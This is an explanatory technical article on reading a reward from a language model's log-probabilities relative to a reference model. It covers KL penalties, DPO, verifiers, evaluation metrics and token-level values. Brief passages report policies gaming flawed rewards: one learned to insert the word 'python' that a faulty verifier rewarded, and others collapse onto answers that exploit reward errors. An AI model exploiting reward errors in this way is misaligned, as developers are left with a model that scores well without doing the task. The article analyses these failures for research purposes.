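# Reading a reward from a language model's own log-probabilities, and when it can replace an external verifier

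## Policies, reference models, KL penalties and verifiers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its attempts a score, called a reward, and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks. The reward normally comes from outside the model, either from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or from a second model or a person who grades the text. But training on a reward changes the probabilities that the model assigns to text, and under certain assumptions a developer can recover the reward from the changed probabilities. The developer could then grade new answers with the model alone.

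### Probabilities of tokens and of answers

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, we draw a token at random according to these probabilities, append it and run the model again on the longer text. If we draw "all", the example model then gives 0.77 to "the".

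The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before position $t$.

Almost everyone works with the logarithms of these probabilities. Lambert gives two reasons in *Course Prereqs*, a primer for a course on training language models: products of many small probabilities become too small for a computer to represent, and sums are easier to differentiate than products. If a thousand tokens each have probability 0.4, the product is roughly $10^{-398}$, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, while the natural logarithms sum to about −916. A log-probability is never above zero, so each further token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged.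 Long answers therefore tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

The last layer of the network outputs one real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to an additive constant. In the example above, the logit of "all" must exceed that of "the" by ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29, but the two logits could be 3.29 and 3 or 0.29 and 0.

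### The policy, the reference model and the penalty

The *Definitions* in the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describe a policy as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Here, the policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a saved copy of that model that stays fixed, usually the version from which training started. The reward is a single number for how desirable an answer is.

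To measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio: the log-probability of a text under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is positive where training has made the text more likely and negative where training has made it less likely. The divergence is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself produces. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and answers one token long:

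| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0.376 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.099 | −0.110 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The last column sums to 0.197, the divergence of the policy from the reference model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.233. Training normally uses the version in the formula, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL penalties in language-model training, calls the reverse KL. Real answers have too many possible texts to sum over, so one estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging their log-ratios, as Lambert explains.

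The standard training objective combines reward and divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The KL-regularised objective is the average reward for a policy's answers over the prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training searches for the policy that maximises this objective, and the KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that token A in the table is the correct answer and has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. The reference model then scores 0.5, since it has no penalty. With β at 0.1, the policy scores 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78, which is better than the reference model. With β at 2, it scores only 0.41, which is worse.

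The KL penalty exists because rewards are imperfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because they exploit errors in the reward. The penalty also limits the policy to answers the reference model can already produce, since it would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

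The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, in which β times the log-ratio of an answer equals its reward up to a constant for each prompt. That solution requires a KL penalty, and much current training doesn't use one. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the objective above but, like other recent work, sets β to zero. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a self-grading method from the same objective but reports a KL coefficient of 0.0 for its own runs. Applying the formula to models trained without the penalty therefore needs further justification, theoretical or experimental.

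### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The dominant training method for tasks with checkable answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. The policy generates several responses to each problem (eight in Yang and colleagues' runs). A program extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the known solution, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones.

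In the widely used GRPO algorithm (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the strength of this effect depends on each answer's advantage. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal.

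Information about correctness enters this loop through the answer key and the program that applies it. But a reward can raise accuracy without containing such information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct more than half of MATH-500 when given 60% of each problem's text.

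### What external verifiers are and what they cost

An external verifier is any source of correctness judgements outside the policy. The answer checker just described requires the least compute. For code, the usual equivalent is to run the program against tests, and for formal mathematics it is a proof checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, points out that such programs give the same output the same score every time, immediately and with almost no compute. They only work for tasks that a program can check, which mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness.

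Elsewhere, developers use models as judges. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish two designs. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added linear layer that outputs a number for an answer. A generative verifier keeps the ordinary next-token output and either writes a critique or gives its verdict through the probability of a word such as "yes". Both designs can grade the final outcome or each step of the reasoning. Grading each step gives more detailed feedback, but human labels for steps are expensive. A single yes-or-no verdict can also be too coarse for a complex request, since an answer may meet some requirements and miss others. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) therefore has a learned verifier judge the answer against a checklist of separate criteria.

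All of these verifiers make mistakes. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, such checkers recognised on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general science questions. Model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, whereas a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. So a substitute for a verifier can make mistakes too, as long as it is good enough compared with the verifier it would replace.

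The kind of error a verifier makes matters as well as the error rate. Random errors mostly slow training, but an error that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, a verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" left the policy with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. This is a reason for caution about any score computed from the policy's own probabilities, because training changes those probabilities directly.

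The answer key used in training covers only problems that were collected with their solutions. A user with a new question usually has no solution to supply, although tests for a piece of code are a partial exception. Yang and colleagues note that the standard way to grade answers after training is to train a separate verifier model. This requires collecting graded answers (500,000 for one reward model they trained for comparison) and then running a second model on every answer. The second model can be larger than the policy. For example, one reward model in their comparison has 72 billion parameters, while the policy has 7 billion. Prompting the policy again to judge its own solution avoids the second model but doubles the inference compute per sample. Yang and colleagues instead read a score from the probability of one preselected token immediately after the answer ends.

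Better verifiers also lengthen training, by amounts that vary a good deal. Gupta and Joshi cite a combination of rule-based and model-based checking that raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. Another system used a small model to check only the answers that the rules had rejected, which gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step.

### Preference pairs

Where nobody can say that an answer is correct, people can often still say which of two answers is better. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The usual way to get from such pairs to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the probability that answer $y_1$ wins against $y_2$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

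$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward higher by 1 gives 0.73. Training adjusts an explicit reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a score that contains an unknown constant for each prompt can still rank two answers to the same prompt, but it may fail to rank answers to different prompts. Such a reward reflects what the people who made the choices preferred, which may not be what was correct.

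### Four measures of a score

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yang and colleagues draw both answers from the solutions to one problem, so adding a constant to every score for that problem would not change their AUROC. If the constant differed between problems, it could well lower an AUROC computed over all problems together.

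Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a score matches the probability that an answer is correct. It is computed by grouping answers into bins by score, taking the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If answers with scores around 0.8 are correct 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of about 0.2. A low ECE does not by itself make a score useful. If 60% of the answers on a test are correct, giving every answer a score of 0.6 produces an ECE of zero but doesn't help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

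Verification F1 applies to verdicts, which Yang and colleagues obtain by accepting an answer if its score exceeds 0.5. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct answers, $a_c$, and the accuracy on incorrect answers, $a_i$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_c\,a_i}{a_c + a_i}$$

(The more common metric of the same name combines precision and recall.) A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 60% of the incorrect ones scores 0.72. One that accepts every answer scores 0, regardless of how many are correct.

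Pairwise accuracy and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, while the other two depend on their values. If every correct answer scored 0.2 and every incorrect one 0.1, the AUROC would be perfect and the verification F1 zero. The order is enough for picking the best of several answers to one problem, but a verifier that must accept or reject a single answer needs a threshold that works across problems.

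We can score an answer using a language model's log-probabilities. Where does the score's information about correctness come from, and when is the score accurate enough to replace an external verifier?

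## How a whole answer's reward is recovered from its probability

For a single prompt, the KL-regularised objective averages, over the policy's answers, the reward minus β times the log-ratio:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Making a high-reward answer more likely raises the average reward, but it also raises that answer's log-ratio, which increases the penalty. The best policy balances these two effects by giving each answer a specific probability. That probability depends on the answer's reward, so we can work backwards from the probability to the reward.

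### The optimal policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the best policy by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence. Because $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, since its values over all answers generally don't add up to one. Their sum is the normalising constant:

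$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$ in place of the denominator, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

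Z depends on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference model, but not on the policy. Training can therefore change only the divergence, which is zero when the policy equals π\* and positive otherwise. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and the objective's value at π\* is β log Z.

In the three-token example from the introduction, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A is correct. With β at 2, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.62. The policy in that example gave A 0.8, which is too far from the reference model at this β, so it did worse than the reference model. With β at 0.1, the optimal probability for A is 0.99995. In both cases B stays 1.5 times as likely as C, as in the reference model, because B and C have the same reward.

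Rafailov and colleagues present the formula for π\* as a known result and cite earlier work, including Peters and Schaal's *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007). Peters and Schaal trained simulated robot arms. Their algorithm multiplies the current policy's probability for each action by a transformed reward (an exponential function in their robot application), normalises the products and fits the next policy to them. This has the same form as π\*, with the current policy in place of the reference model. But the algorithm has no KL penalty or fixed reference model, so the paper is a forerunner of the result rather than its first statement. *Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to both Rafailov and colleagues and a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues.

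### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the whole-answer score, which the literature calls the implicit reward. Computing it takes one pass of each model over the answer. (The formula concerns complete answers. A single token's log-ratio also depends on the rewards of the answers that could follow it.)

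The score leaves out the second term, β log Z, which is constant for a given prompt. This term is also the highest value that any policy can reach on the objective for that prompt, so the score equals the reward minus that value.

Calculating Z exactly would mean summing over every possible text. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes Z as the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, which suggests it could be estimated from samples. But if β is 0.1, a correct answer with a reward of 1 contributes about 22,026 to the average and a wrong one with a reward of 0 contributes 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many sampled answers happen to be correct. The estimate also requires the reward of every sampled answer, which someone without a verifier doesn't have.

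For two answers to the same prompt, Z isn't needed:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

An optimal policy therefore ranks the answers to one prompt correctly and recovers the exact differences between their rewards.

### Correct and incorrect answers when β is 0.1

If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, then $Z = p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p$. The table's values are calculated from this formula with β = 0.1, not taken from a paper or measured on a trained model.

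| Reference model's success rate | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer | Optimal policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.001 | −0.999 | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.069 | −0.931 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.460 | −0.540 | 99.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.980 | −0.020 | 18% |

In every row, the correct answer's score is positive, the wrong answer's is negative, and the two differ by 1. But the size of a score can't be compared between prompts. All the correct answers have the same reward, yet their scores range from 0.001 to 0.980, because the score reflects how much training had to change the model, which is very little when the reference model already solves the problem almost every time.

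An acceptance threshold of 0.5 would suit a score that estimates the reward itself, but here it would therefore reject the correct answers in the first three rows. With β = 0.1, a correct answer passes this threshold only if the reference model's success rate is below about 0.7%. A threshold of zero works if the policy is exactly optimal, but it leaves almost no room for error on easy problems. In the first row, a correct answer's score is negative if the policy gives that answer 2% less probability than the optimum does.

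If answers can earn partial credit, a worse answer to one prompt can also score higher than a better answer to another. On a prompt where β log Z is 0.9, an answer with a reward of 0.8 scores −0.1. On a prompt where β log Z is 0.5, an answer with a reward of 0.6 scores 0.1.

The last column gives a rough test of whether a real policy is near the optimum. If training with β = 0.1 raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 30%, the policy is still far from π\*, whose success rate is above 99%.

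### Direct Preference Optimization

The cancellation of Z is the basis of a widely used training method. Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model with the difference between the two whole-answer scores, which gives a loss for each preference pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

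Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises this loss over a fixed dataset of pairs. It is the usual loss for an explicit reward model, with the whole-answer score in place of the reward model's output. Training then needs no separate reward network and no sampling from the policy. The update gives more weight to pairs that the current scores rank wrongly. The weight is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the chosen answer's score is higher by 3.

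At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and each recorded choice has a probability of 0.5. The starting model may already give correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the log-ratio subtracts out that knowledge. The labels in the preference pairs then move the scores away from zero, although the model's existing knowledge can affect how the change carries over to answers outside the dataset.

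Pairs also fix the scale of the score, and that scale may not suit correctness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that the worse answer is still preferred in 27% of comparisons. If an answer key produces the pairs, the correct answer is preferred every time. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that preferences without any randomness require an unbounded reward. Further training can therefore keep widening the gap, so it no longer matches a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

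Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO by the quality of the text it produced. In one experiment, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence than PPO (proximal policy optimization, an established reinforcement learning algorithm), even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's output. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. These results are good evidence that the loss trains a policy well, but they don't measure how accurately the policy's log-ratios grade answers.

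### What the inversion requires

The reward formula is exact only if the policy is optimal, β and the reference model are known, and the reference model assigns each graded answer a probability above zero.

An error in β is the least harmful, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number, which changes the gaps between answers but not their order. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, so reading the summarisation policy with the default value would make every difference five times too small. If β was zero in training, no value of β recovers the reward. Any policy that gives only answers with the highest reward is then optimal, however it divides the probability among them, so two equally correct answers can have very different log-ratios.

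The penalty must also be the reverse KL divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the optimal policy for a KL penalty in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy. Solving it for the reward gives a constant minus $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. The log-ratio still puts answers in the right order, but the differences between their scores are wrong.

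A mistake about the reference model can change the order. Suppose that, compared with the true reference model, the assumed one gives the first of two equally good answers four times as much probability and the second the same. With β at 0.1, the first answer's score comes out 0.14 too low. Such mistakes are easy to make because the reference model isn't always a single saved copy. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, study a method that trains in rounds, with the previous round's policy as the reference model. They add a second penalty for moving away from the original base model and show that the two penalties together act as one, whose reference model is a geometric mixture:

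$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{previous}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here α is the share of the penalty that refers to the previous policy. Computing the score against the base model alone gives a different result. Even without the second penalty, the log-ratio between the final policy and the base model adds up the changes from all the rounds. If each round reached its optimum for the same reward and β, three rounds would make every gap three times too large.

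Language models nearly always meet the support condition formally, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. But in practice, many answers are so unlikely that they never appear in the training data or the policy's samples.

### The error of an imperfect policy

Real training stops short of the optimum. Splitting the log-ratio of the actual policy π into two parts shows what this does to the score:

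$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The last term is the error. It is positive for answers that the policy gives more often than the optimum would and negative for answers that it gives less often. The three-token policy from the introduction illustrates this, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, β at 0.1 and β log Z at 0.931:

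| Token | Reward | Score | Score + β log Z | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.047 | 0.978 | −0.022 |
| B | 0 | −0.110 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| C | 0 | −0.069 | 0.861 | 0.861 |

A still ranks first, but the gap between A's and B's scores is 0.157 when it should be 1. Training has only reduced B's probability to 0.1, whereas the optimum is about 0.00003. B and C also have different scores even though both are wrong.

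The rewritten objective gives the policy's shortfall, which is the difference between the best possible value and the value it achieves:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right]$$

So the shortfall equals the average error over the policy's own answers. In the example, that is 0.8 × (−0.022) + 0.1 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.861, or 0.150, which matches the difference between 0.931 and the policy's 0.780 up to rounding. This average is never negative, so a policy that falls short overestimates the reward of its own answers on average, once β log Z is added back.

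A small shortfall in the objective doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every answer, because the average gives almost no weight to answers that the policy seldom produces. For example, a correct answer with unusual wording might have an optimal probability of one in a million. If the actual policy gives it one in a trillion and is otherwise near-perfect, then with β at 0.1 the loss on the objective is only about one ten-millionth. But the answer's score is 1.38 too low, which is enough to rank it below a wrong answer. Small errors can also add up in long answers, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens.

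Good performance on the objective limits the average error on the policy's own output, but it implies very little about the error on other text. This matters for any verifier that has to grade text from elsewhere, such as a solution by another model or a student. Good performance also doesn't bound the error on each individual answer, since nearly every long answer has a tiny probability by itself.

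### Coverage in preference training

Another problem with DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample from the policy to check which answers have become more likely. Song and colleagues study this in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers a policy might give. They assume that the reward DPO learns has an average squared error of at most ε on answers drawn from the reference model, and ask whether the resulting policy must be good.

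The counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model never produces the third. If β is 0.1 and the scores of the first two answers are 0.01 too low, then ε is 0.0001 and the probability of each of those answers is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. Together they keep 90.5% of the total probability, so the third answer gets the remaining 9.5%. Since the reference model gives that answer zero probability, the KL divergence and the answer's score are both infinite.

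For a real model, the reference probability would be tiny rather than zero. If it were $10^{-20}$, the third answer would score about 4.4, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A small error on familiar answers can therefore produce a much larger error on an unfamiliar one.

Song and colleagues prove that, under global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that any policy can have on any answer. Because the shortfall equals the average score error over the policy's own answers, the same bound applies to that error. However, the bound is too loose to be useful for long texts. The reference model may give a particular thousand-token answer a probability of about $10^{-398}$, and if a policy could produce that answer with probability 1, $C$ would be at least $10^{398}$.

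Reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy needs only a weaker coverage condition. If the reward model's output stays between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, or 20 when R′ is 1 and β is 0.1. Coverage then matters only for policies within that bound. But Song and colleagues warn that a limited divergence still allows exponentially large probability ratios on individual answers, so the weaker condition can also fail to give a useful guarantee.

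They conclude that it is unrealistic to expect the log-ratio to equal the reward exactly for every answer, although claims that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning often assume this equality. Supervised training can at most be expected to make the log-ratio accurate on average over answers like those in the data.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also concludes that methods that don't penalise uncertainty about the reward generally need data covering all candidate policies, and that adding supervised training to DPO doesn't remove this requirement. *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes DPO's weaker guarantee to the same cause and favours a variant with an additional chi-squared penalty.

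The drift also appears in practice. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with HyPO, a hybrid method that also samples unlabelled answers from the policy and penalises their divergence from the reference model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced that divergence from 69.0 to 49.0 and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Since the extra samples had no labels, the improvement came from controlling where the policy put its probability. The experiment supports the account of drift, but Song and colleagues didn't test the log-ratios as grades, so it doesn't show how drift affects verification.

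Coverage also matters for the threshold of zero. Several groups have observed that DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of −2 and −3 fit a pair as well as 1 and 0. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, which may be better or worse than those in it. Either way, the chosen answer has a negative score, so a threshold of zero would reject it even though it still scores higher than the rejected answer.

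### Every policy is optimal for some reward

If a policy satisfied all the conditions exactly, its log-ratios would give the reward it maximises, but the formula does not guarantee that this reward measures correctness.

Take any policy π and define a reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Putting this into the formula for Z gives

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1$$

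and the optimal policy for that reward is π itself. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, state the result in this form: a policy is always optimal for its own whole-answer score, and adding a constant for each prompt makes no difference. An untrained policy is optimal for a reward of zero on everything. The policy from the arithmetic experiment that learned to write "python" because a faulty verifier rewarded it is optimal for some reward as well, and its log-ratios would favour answers containing that word.

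Rafailov and colleagues prove a uniqueness result that is compatible with this, though it may seem to contradict it. They group together all rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt. For a given β and a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability, each group contains exactly one reward that a log-ratio can equal, the one for which Z is 1. A policy determines its reward up to a constant for each prompt, but this is true of any policy, so that reward may have nothing to do with the one the developer wanted.

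The error formula can't resolve this either, because it contains π\*, the optimal policy for the intended reward, and computing π\* requires that reward. An error of zero is consistent with every number someone can compute from the two models' probabilities alone.

Evidence that a score tracks correctness must therefore come from outside the formula. One source is the training history, if the reward was correctness and training came close to the optimum. In Yamashita and colleagues' coding experiments, for example, the test results determine which rankings of the programs training should favour, while the policy's scores determine how probable each ranking is.

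The other source is a direct comparison with graded answers. Kim and colleagues trained a small module whose outputs steer a larger frozen model, and treated the module's summed log-probabilities as a reward, up to scale and a shift. On the test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, correct answers had higher sums than wrong ones, and training widened the difference. There was already some difference before training because they summed raw log-probabilities; a log-ratio between the module and its starting point would have been zero for every answer at that stage. The training reward came from a rule that checked final answers against the known solutions to GSM8K's training problems, so what the module learned about correctness during training came from the answer key.

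## What a single token's log-probability measures

The whole-answer formula treats an answer as one choice among all possible texts. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token has its own log-ratio. Under an optimal policy, this log-ratio measures how much the token improves the answer's prospects, not whether the answer is correct.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a series of states and actions. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The series ends when the model writes an end token. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this description to extend the theory behind DPO from whole answers to single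 tokens.

Each token has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and these rewards add up to the reward of the answer. With an answer checker, the last token has the reward for the complete answer and every earlier token has a reward of zero. An answer's log-ratio is also the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the KL-regularised objective for one prompt becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right]$$

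Most tokens earn nothing themselves, but they affect what can follow. The soft value $V(s)$ is the highest total of rewards minus penalties that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. It is zero once the answer has ended. The soft action value $Q(s,a)$ is the corresponding total if the next token is $a$, leaving out the penalty for choosing $a$:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

In each state, the best policy maximises the average of $Q(s,a)$ minus β times the token's log-ratio. This is the problem from the whole-answer derivation, with tokens in place of answers and Q in place of the reward, so it has the same solution:

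$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. Unlike GRPO's advantage, which compares complete answers within a group, it compares a token with the alternatives at the same point in the text. The value V is "soft" because it lies between a maximum and an average. As β approaches zero, V approaches the highest Q of any token, and for very large β it approaches the average Q under the reference model.

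Rafailov and colleagues write this result with $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$ included in Q, so their Q − V equals $\beta \log \pi^*$, and the reference model's term has to be subtracted to get the log-ratio. Before DPO, *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proved a similar token-level result for sequence prediction, working backwards from the last token, with an entropy bonus and no reference model.

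### From tokens back to the whole answer

Substituting the definition of Q into the advantage gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When we add this up over an answer, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping. Since the value at the end is zero, only the answer's reward and the value at the start remain:

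$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - V(s_0)$$

The starting value is β log Z, the most that any policy can achieve on the prompt. The sum is therefore the whole-answer score from the previous section.

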